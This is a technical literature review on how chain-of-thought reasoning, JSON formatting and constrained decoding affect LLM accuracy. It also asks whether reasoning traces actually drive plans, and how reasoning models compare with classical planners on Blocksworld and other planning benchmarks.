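### What JSON mode changed

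JSON mode must have helped in some way other than guaranteeing valid JSON, because almost none of the plans that failed without it were unreadable.

JSON mode may have stopped the model from reasoning in the response. It normally applies to the whole response, which leaves no room for ordinary text before the plan, and the required format has no field for reasoning. If the model wrote only the plan, the rerun was direct prompting with two solved examples, so a score slightly above the original direct-prompting score would be unsurprising.

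Chen and colleagues don't report whether the model still wrote out its reasoning in the rerun. They also ran it only once, with one model, and report no direct-prompting run in JSON mode:

| Prompt | Ordinary output | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 57.9% | not reported |
| Chain-of-thought | 36.1% | 62.2% |

Without a score for direct prompting in JSON mode, we can't tell whether the reasoning contributed to the recovery to 62%, because direct prompting might have done as well.

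With the ReAct prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 144 tasks without JSON mode. Like the chain-of-thought prompt, the ReAct prompt asks for free text followed by a JSON plan in one response, so the problem with chain-of-thought seems to have a more specific cause than combining reasoning and JSON.

### Reasoning that weakens instruction-following

Instruction clash is the claim that reasoning harms a plan's format. Other research supports the broader claim that reasoning makes a model worse at following instructions.

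*When Thinking Fails* (2025) compares answers with and without reasoning on two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. IFEval uses constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The researchers read all 541 IFEval samples and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, and found cases where reasoning helped the answer meet a constraint and cases where it caused the answer to break one. They also analyzed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, to study how reasoning draws the model's focus away from the constraints.

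This could easily happen in a tool workflow. By the time the model starts the JSON, it may have written several paragraphs since the instruction to number from 0, and those paragraphs may use a different numbering.

But reasoning doesn't always weaken instruction-following. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which training models to write thoughts before answering improved their instruction-following. The paper also switches the thinking mode on and off in the same model and scores each IFEval constraint separately, because reasoning may fix some errors while causing others. An overall score can hide these changes, so a study of structured plans should report which rules the model broke as well as how many plans failed.

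### Formats that weaken reasoning

Most research on structured output is about the opposite problem, where having to write JSON makes the reasoning worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to it by testing models on math word problems, word puzzles and questions about shuffled objects. The models answered in ordinary language, in a format requested in the prompt, or in JSON mode. Accuracy on these reasoning tasks generally fell as the format restrictions became stricter, but JSON mode helped on some classification tasks.

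One cause was the order of the fields. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because the answer came before any reasoning, the experiment effectively compared direct prompting with chain-of-thought.

Unreadable output probably explains one of the largest losses, though Tam and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain the losses in general. On the math problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt merely asked for JSON and 23% when it also specified the fields. The program could not parse about 60% of the model's JSON answers to these problems, enough to account for nearly all of the difference.

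Kurt sharply criticized the study in *Say What You Mean*. He works at .txt, which develops software for structured output, so he has a stake in the question. One of the original JSON-mode prompts told the model that it "must use the tool", but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured output then did slightly better than unstructured output on all three, scoring 77% against 73% on the last-letter puzzle, for example.

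Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated Kurt's test and got similar results for Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o mini, structured and ordinary-language output scored about the same on the math problems and the word puzzle, but not on shuffled objects, the task closest to following a plan. There, with three solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 92.7% in ordinary language and 65.9% when the API enforced a JSON schema, a formal description of the required fields. Without examples, the scores were 95.1% and 89.8%. So Kurt was right about the flawed prompts, but better prompts didn't remove the problem everywhere.

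A later study, *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025), ruled out the order of the fields as the only cause. A model planned how to reason about each problem, rather than what actions to take in the world, and then followed its plan. In one condition, the plan was a JSON template that the model designed for that problem and filled in, with the reasoning before the final answer. In the other, the plan was ordinary text.

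On 200 competition math problems, Llama 3.1 405B solved 63.5% with JSON plans and 75.5% with plans in ordinary text. Mistral Large solved 67.5% and 76.5%, respectively. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, both models did only about two points better with ordinary text when the prompt had no examples.

### How much the schema asks for

The size of the effect also depends on how much the model has to write in the required format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 difficult math problems with increasingly elaborate JSON formats. The answer-only version has no field for reasoning, the light version has one, and the medium version has a list of steps. The heavy version has nested fields for understanding the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach and checking each step. These are the average scores:

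| Model | Free reasoning | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A single reasoning field did no harm, but the heavy format badly hurt three of the four models. GPT-4o's 17% in the answer-only condition is a separate problem, because that format left no space to reason.

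The heavy format also needs a longer prompt, so Fan wrote an equally detailed prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary text. Haiku scored 80.7% with the detailed text prompt and 52.5% with heavy JSON. Longer instructions therefore explain only a small part of the loss.

Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so only models with capacity to spare can do both. For Haiku, much of the problem was the token limit. About half of its heavy-JSON responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before they were finished. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought its score up to 84.0%, close to the 88.7% it reached with free reasoning. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for Fan's theory, because none of its responses reached the limit and a higher limit barely helped.

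The claim that strong models are unaffected is less certain. When Fan later repeated the heavy condition with Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the API, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so it could also reflect a real weakness with heavy formats.

Fan also compared common ways of getting structured output from a model. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the problems with free reasoning, 51% in JSON mode and 34% with the heavy format. The 9-point drop in JSON mode could be due to chance. The average response also shrank in JSON mode, from 752 tokens to 436, and DeepSeek-V3.2 may have written less too.

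The worst result, 10%, came from forced function calling, in which the API requires the model to respond with a tool call. The models then wrote the call's arguments without writing any reasoning first. When GPT-4o mini could choose whether to call the tool, it usually answered in text, and its score returned to 57%. This is a concern for tool workflows, where function calling is common, although the task was to submit the answer to a math problem, not to plan a series of calls.

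### Constrained decoding

An API can guarantee a format with constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, a program removes every token that would break the rules of the format. If V is the set of tokens that the rules allow next, the new probability of an allowed token x is

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(v), summed over every v in V

Suppose the flood tool's dependency must be a number, and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.5, "0" a probability of 0.3, and a word a probability of 0.2. The program removes the word, so "1" rises to 0.625 and "0" to 0.375. The output is now certain to be a number, but the wrong number, 0, has also become more likely, because the rules describe the form of the plan and not which file the tool needs.

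Many researchers suspected that this filtering caused the harm to reasoning. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated its effect from that of the prompt. They tested six open models on math, science and logic questions, using four formats. Asking for a format without enforcing it lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Adding constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

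Asking for a format seems to cause many of its errors by changing how much the model writes. The structured answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases. Models were most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the structured answer was much shorter or much longer.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it. These formats were simple, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Haiku also did well with Fan's similar light format, so both studies suggest that simple formats are safe for Haiku. Fan's results show that an elaborate format can cause trouble, especially with a tight token limit.

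### Reason first, format later

The most direct remedy is to use two calls. The model solves the problem in ordinary language in the first call, then converts the solution to the required format in the second. Tam and colleagues found that this kept accuracy almost as high as with free text for most models, although Llama 3 8B made some mistakes in the conversion.

Lee and colleagues compared two calls with a single structured answer in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two calls improved accuracy by an average of 6.8 points. The gain was statistically significant in 42 combinations, and accuracy fell significantly in only two. Using two calls takes longer and requires roughly twice as many tokens.

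Letting the model think in a separate hidden trace before writing the structured answer produced a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 combinations. Most of those losses were on logic puzzles, so the safer choice may depend on the task.

Both stages can also go in a single response, which avoids a second model call. Fan told the models to think in ordinary text first and then write the JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering about 80% and 87%, respectively, of what they had lost by reasoning inside the heavy format.

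DeepSeek-V3.2's chain-of-thought prompt already used this order, with free-form reasoning first and JSON at the end. Chen and colleagues therefore blame the collapse on the same arrangement that Fan recommends. This is another reason to suspect a narrow fault, such as misnumbered steps, rather than a general conflict between reasoning and structure.

Constrained decoding can also start after the reasoning ends. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the program enforces the format from then on. Lee and colleagues say this recovers lost accuracy without a second call. The disaster prompts already ask the model to write "The structured task plan is:" before the JSON, so that phrase could serve as the trigger.

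It is uncertain how much these remedies would help with tool plans. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where part of the answer is in the format. Converting a one-line math answer to JSON is mostly copying, but converting a tool plan requires getting every file name, output name and step number right, so the second call would need the tool descriptions as well as the first answer. Format rules could force the steps to run 0, 1, 2, which would prevent the mistake that DeepSeek-V3.2 may have made, but they would still accept a plan that sends unconverted rainfall data to the flood tool.

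## Does it matter what the reasoning trace says?

The remedies in the previous section protect the reasoning trace from the format, on the assumption that the model uses the trace to write its plan. But a trace could improve a plan in at least three ways, and only one of them depends on what the text means:

- Its content may guide the plan. After writing that C has to come off first, the model can read that line and start with C.
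- Its length may buy computation. Every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, even if the token is a dot.
- Its form may act as a cue. Step-by-step text often precedes careful answers in the training data, so it may lead the model to write one.

These explanations make different predictions about the gain when researchers tamper with the trace:

| Explanation | Wrong content, same form | Filler of the same length | No trace |
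|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Gain disappears, and errors may enter the plan | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Length | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Form | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears, unless something else gives the cue |

All three can be partly right, because the effect of tampering with a trace depends on whether it happens during or after training. A model that trains on meaningless traces may learn to manage without meaningful ones. Editing a trace that a trained model has just written tests whether that model relies on it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing this by changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

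### Planning with another maze's trace

Traces in ordinary language are hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on a task where a program can check every line. Stechly and Kambhampati, who questioned chain-of-thought in Blocksworld, are among the co-authors. The model has to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid with walls. Its trace is a log of A*, the search algorithm described earlier, with lines like these (an invented example):

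```
create 4 7 c3 c9
close 4 7 c3 c9
```

The first line adds the cell at column 4, row 7 to the list of cells to explore. This cell is 3 steps from the start and an estimated 9 from the goal. The second line marks the cell as explored. A trace is valid if every line is a legal step of the search, the search reaches the goal, and the plan matches the path the search found.

The researchers trained small models from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some learned to write a correct trace and then the plan. Others learned from swapped data, in which every maze had its own correct plan but the trace of a different maze. These are the shares of correct plans on 1,000 new mazes of each kind:

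| Training mazes | Training text | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Plan only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | Correct trace and plan | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped trace and plan | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct trace and plan | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped trace and plan | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

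The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they planned about as well as the others or much better. Their traces described the wrong maze, so guidance from the content can't explain why they outperformed models trained on plans alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a trace's length from that of its form. Doing so would require training another model on equally long filler.

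Swapped traces may have an advantage partly because they are easier to write. Across all the test mazes, 31% of the traces from the random-walls model trained on correct data contained a malformed line, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. Many runs also reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without a correct plan. A model that imitates a real search has to keep track of an unfamiliar maze for thousands of tokens, while a model trained on swapped traces only has to write a typical trace.

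In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered when nearly all were swapped. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests something similar. But the initial drop could also have happened because the model had been using correct traces and could no longer rely on them.

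The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the random-walls model for correct plans, regardless of the traces that preceded them. Its accuracy on random-walls mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### When the content does matter

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which was already pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. They consider the results largely consistent with those of the small models, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 1.3% to 98.0% on mazes without loops. However, training on plans alone raised it to 99.7%. On mazes with long corridors, accuracy was 78.2% after training on plans alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones, so only the correct traces helped. In the caves, however, the model trained on plans alone did best.

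A follow-up with some of the same researchers found an even clearer role for content. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial math problems in which each quantity depends on others, so a solver has to work out what to calculate and in what order. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations:

| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
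|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped trace | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

On long problems, accuracy with the swapped traces was close to the 15% or so that always answering zero would score. At every level in the table, the swapped traces did slightly worse than no trace, which we wouldn't expect if a trace helped only because of its length or form.

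The shuffled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. Shuffling the words of the first few sentences makes the whole trace fail the check, but the names and numbers are still there and the later sentences remain readable. The model performed almost as well when the shuffling was light. It is unclear why irrelevant traces helped so much in the mazes and not here.

Editing traces after training gives equally mixed results. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested a driving model that reasons in words before it acts. When they replaced its reasoning with an incorrect trace and kept the camera images the same, its navigation decision score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The drop shows that the model used the trace, but not that it needed one. Models trained to choose the action first and explain it afterwards did better than both models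 that reasoned first and models that never wrote reasoning.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports the opposite for two other driving models. They planned nearly identical paths whether the inserted reasoning called for emergency braking, a turn or fast acceleration, as long as they had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) also found only a weak link between reasoning and action in four models. Whether a trace controls a plan evidently depends on how the developers built and trained the model.

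The effect of changing a trace also depends on which part changes. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited the traces of Qwen3 models on questions the models had answered correctly. Replacing the right answer inside the trace with a wrong one made 40% to 64% of the final answers wrong, even though the models could still read all the evidence. Deleting a step made only 5% to 16% wrong. If plans work the same way, a draft plan near the end of a trace would matter more than the arguments leading up to it.

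### Dots, wrong examples and artificial cues

Tests of whether length alone helps go back to 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues found that a row of dots didn't help. Some newer models benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), putting 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on a simple task that required recalling a fact and doing addition. Scrambled numbers and letters helped less, and filler before the question didn't help.

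A longer trace can therefore add some useful computation. But filler dots can't record intermediate results such as "A is clear", so in theory they are a poor substitute for written steps when a model has to track blocks through a long plan.

Early evidence that form matters came from 2023 work showing that chain-of-thought prompting can work even when the reasoning in the prompt is invalid (cited in He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*). Similarly, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that the structure of long traces was critical in training, while errors in individual steps had little effect. Results from the placebo thoughts in the ReAct experiments were less consistent, since the placebos badly hurt at least one model's performance.

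He and colleagues gave the cue without any reasoning text. They identified internal features whose activity differed between chain-of-thought and direct prompts, then boosted one or a few of them as the model began its answer to a direct prompt. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school math problems from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The model usually wrote out some steps before its answer, so the cue may start the reasoning while accuracy still depends on the content of the steps.

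### Steering a direct prompt

A November 2026 study went further and largely replaced the trace with a change to the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes at each token. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this separately for every question:

1. They had the model answer with chain-of-thought and saved its hidden state at every token of the trace.
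2. They gave it the same question with a direct prompt, replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one of the saved states, and let it answer. They repeated this for each saved state.
3. They averaged the states that led to a correct answer, c⁺, and those that led to a wrong one, c⁻.
4. They ran the direct prompt again, but first rotated its last hidden state to point in the direction of c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

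Across 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy was 46% with the ordinary direct prompt, 69% with chain-of-thought and 85% with the rotation. The model wrote an average of 197 tokens per question with chain-of-thought and 19 after the rotation. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was 52% with the direct prompt, 77% with chain-of-thought and 86% with the rotation.

None of the 25 tasks requires the model to produce a plan. The closest are Navigate, where the model must say whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, and the tasks about tracking shuffled objects. These test whether a model can follow actions that someone else chose, which is only part of planning.

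The method also needs the correct answer to sort the hidden states, so it can't yet solve a new problem. Averaging the directions for a whole task left Llama at 46%, the same as without steering. A program that predicted the direction from the direct prompt did no better.

The comparison therefore favors steering, which draws on many attempts that the researchers have already graded, while chain-of-thought gets one attempt without access to the correct answers. For a yes-or-no question, the steering direction might simply encode the right answer. That is less likely for the school math problems, where Llama still wrote out short calculations, averaging 39 tokens.

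The 19-token count also excludes most of the computation, because the model had to write the full trace before anyone could build the direction. The study shows that a model can reach the answer without the full trace in its context, but not that it could have done so without the computation used to write that trace. For Blocksworld, the equivalent method would require a valid plan, or at least a plan checker, and many trial runs for each problem.

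### Does the model choose before it reasons?

If a model has settled on an action before it writes any reasoning, the trace can't fully explain the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested for this in two reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it didn't, the probe scored the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time.

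The researchers then pushed the hidden state toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and called the tool. Its trace didn't mention the push, which had caused the call.

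Other choices seem to form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and abstaining. A probe could barely predict the choice from the first three quarters of the trace, but predicted it almost perfectly at the end. On the multi-step puzzles in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe did no better than chance before the reasoning began.

This difference makes sense because a model can often match a tool to a request from the prompt alone, but it usually can't determine the sixth action of a plan without working out the first five. A trace may therefore be a poor record of why a model picked the flood tool but a better record of how it ordered the steps, though none of these studies tested whole plans.

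### What a trace can tell a person who checks a plan

Whether a trace is valid doesn't establish whether the plan is correct. In about 8% of the runs from the no-loops maze model trained on correct traces, the search was legal but the plan didn't match the path the search had found. In a separate test by Valmeekam and colleagues on mazes longer than those in training, nearly half of the correct plans in the hardest group came with invalid traces.

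The faults can also be hard to see. On the longest math problems, Puduppully and colleagues found invalid traces behind 31.6% of the correct answers. About half of those traces had no arithmetic or formatting errors, but nearly all of that half used the wrong quantity at some step, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem.

A long trace also doesn't mean the problem was hard. When the maze researchers removed the maze and left open space between start and goal, a model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often wrote more than 32,000 tokens. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) concludes that length reflects how unfamiliar a problem is, not how much computation it requires.

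Still, errors in a trace can be a useful sign that the plan may be wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, used a language model to turn each step of Qwen3-8B's traces into a formal operation, and a program to check whether the step was possible at that point. Their tasks included problems from PlanBench. Qwen3-8B's own checks caught fewer than a third of the impossible steps. Most of the wrong answers depended on such steps, but few of the correct ones did. A plan is therefore worth checking more closely if its trace has, for example, the hand picking up block A while C is still on top of it.

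Where VAL or a simulator can check the plan, that check is better evidence than anything in the trace. The trace is more useful for things a plan checker can't test, such as how the model interpreted an ambiguous request. If the trace shows that the model took "the latest radar file" to mean yesterday's, the user can correct it before any tool runs. But the plan may depend on an assumption that the trace doesn't mention, and the stated reason for a choice may not be the real one. One can test a stated assumption by changing it, running the model again and seeing whether the plan changes.

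## Does the choice of prompt still matter for models trained to reason?

In most of the experiments so far, whether the model reasoned depended on the prompt. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long trace before they answer because their developers trained them to. This training seems to help a great deal, while also asking the model to think step by step seems to add little. In one test described below, GPT-3.5 solved none of 360 planning problems and GPT-5 solved 205 with the same prompt.

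### How training produces a trace

Developers usually train reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Given a problem x, the model writes a trace z and then an answer y. Training adjusts the model to maximize

E[1{y = y*}]

where y* is the correct answer, 1{…} equals 1 if the answer matches it and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over problems and over the traces and answers the model samples. For planning problems, VAL's verdict could replace the comparison with y*. The trace doesn't appear in the reward. Training therefore reinforces any habit that tends to end in a right answer, such as checking a precondition or abandoning a bad start.

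Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared this kind of training with simply prompting a model to think. They replaced the program that checks answers with a model that predicts which responses people prefer. These are average scores on seven benchmarks, mostly of chat, writing and general knowledge:

| Model | Untrained, no thinking | Untrained, prompted to think | Trained without thinking | Trained to think |
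|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9 | 10.6 | 33.5 | 36.4 |

Prompting models to think made them slightly worse if they had not been trained to do so, while the models trained to think beat their counterparts by about 3 points. The best 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 54.1 on chat and creative writing, compared with 32.1 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which does not use long reasoning.

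None of these tasks required a plan that a program could execute, so the numbers don't carry over to tool workflows. The study also found that models trained to reason about math scored 10 to 25 points lower at chat than models trained on ordinary requests. So a model that reasons well about equations may not reason well about which file a flood tool needs.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

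Claims that "reasoning helps planning" can rest on any of these:

| Comparison | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt against prompt | The instructions | The model and its settings |
| Thinking on against thinking off | Whether the model writes its trained trace | The model and the prompt |
| Reasoning model against ordinary model | The training | The prompt |

A user can learn whether to add "think step by step" only from a comparison of prompts. The ACPBench-Hard study mixed the first two comparisons. o1 is better than GPT-4, but besides training to reason, the two models differ in age, training data and probably much else. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left reasoning models out of their comparison of strategies because these models "internalise part of what these methods externalise".

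### When "direct" prompting isn't direct

A model may reason in its visible answer even when thinking is switched off and it has been told not to reason. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this distorts comparisons. They asked models for only the final answer. In a stricter condition, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

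The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off. On competition math, a chain-of-thought prompt improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, the model wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions, and all the long answers sampled contained reasoning.

If w is the share of long answers, and long answers do about as well as chain-of-thought, then

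gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the actual 2.7. A small measured gain can therefore mean either that reasoning doesn't help or that the model was already reasoning.

Solved examples matter here too. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with answers but no reasoning in the prompt, the share of long answers on school math fell from 43.7% to 4.0% across 29 open models. If planning works the same way, adding solved plans to a direct prompt would bring it closer to real direct prompting, and studies without such examples would make chain-of-thought look weaker than it is. However, these tests covered math, logic and general questions, not planning.

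The problem is getting harder to avoid, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. With these models, "direct prompting" means asking for a plan without a visible explanation, and the model may still reason before it answers.

### Telling a reasoning model to reason

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, with each question asked 25 times per condition. One condition required an immediate answer, and another added "Think step by step" to the prompt.

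The instruction improved the average accuracy of the ordinary models, by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the reasoning models, it improved average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3%. It also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right on all 25 attempts fell by 13.1%, so extra reasoning can make a model less consistent.

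These results are for 2025 models answering multiple-choice questions. In DisasterBench, the chain-of-thought prompt raised the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking by about 9 points each, though the solved examples in the prompt may explain the gain. A model can't work out by reasoning what format a particular program requires for file references, so examples of the format can still help a model that reasons without being prompted to.

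### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems, which have at most five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B, the best 2024 model not trained to reason, solved 62.6%. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues reported in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 97.8%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while no model not trained to reason had solved more than 5%.

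Without a method written specially for Blocksworld, no prompt in the earlier sections produced nearly as large an improvement as this. But o1-preview still solved only about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 actions, and it recognized only 27% of the Blocksworld problems that had no solution, a figure cited by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. By the time Sys2Bench tested the full o1, ordinary Blocksworld at this size was nearly solved.

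Reasoning models use more tokens when a planning problem has unfamiliar names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a problem in Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of Blocksworld, far more than it needed for the original. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on both versions, but smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 did particularly badly on the renamed one.

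### Against dedicated planning programs

PlanBench is now too easy to separate the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 actions. Each model got one attempt, without tools, and VAL checked the plan. The prompt contained two solved problems from other domains and asked for only the plan, so this was direct prompting.

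The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. These are the numbers of problems solved, including results for Gemini 3.1 Pro from a later revision of the paper:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
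| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won tracks of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems, but its lead comes from particular domains. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where an agent collects tools along a path, while the best planner solved 38. In Rovers, however, it solved 16 and the planner LAMA solved 34. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, slightly more than Gemini did. The planners often finish in seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialized chips.

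In its Blocksworld traces, Gemini often starts by putting every block on the table, as in the universal algorithm that Stechly and colleagues had to write into their prompt. A reasoning model can therefore supply the method without being given it, at least in a domain as well known as this one.

Familiarity with the domains doesn't fully explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance. Even with random names, it consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure in its traces, so it may have remembered something useful about them. But in the four domains it never identified, random names reduced the number of problems it solved only from 141 to 134. The number also fell by seven in the four it did identify, from 104 to 97, so recognizing a domain didn't obviously reduce the drop.

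Other models depended on names much more. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 72B, a model not trained to reason, 40 small Blocksworld problems and renamed more and more of the symbols. Its success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, a relative loss of about 41%. DeepSeek-R1 lost the same proportion in Corrêa's test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. The two tests used very different problems, but the results suggest that training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it can plan without meaningful names.

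Skill at long plans also doesn't guarantee skill at short tool workflows. With direct prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference plan on only 68.2% of the much shorter disaster workflows. A PDDL file states every precondition exactly, while the disaster prompts describe the tools in words.

### Can they find the shortest plan?

In April 2026, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds shortest plans in Blocksworld. They built most of the problems so that a formula gives the answer. The goal is a single tower of n target blocks, and each target starts in a different tower with d other blocks above it. The shortest plan then has

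2 · Σd + 2(n − 1)

actions, because every covering block takes two actions to remove and every target except the bottom one takes two actions to stack. In one problem, b3 has to go on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions, and Gemini found one of that length.

The researchers scaled up different features of the problem:

| Problems | What grows | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
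|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of the towers | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of towers and targets | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | The same, with two targets per tower | 18 of 50 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, towers and targets together | 16 of 33 | 16 |

(The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, but the detailed results add up to 33% and 36%.)

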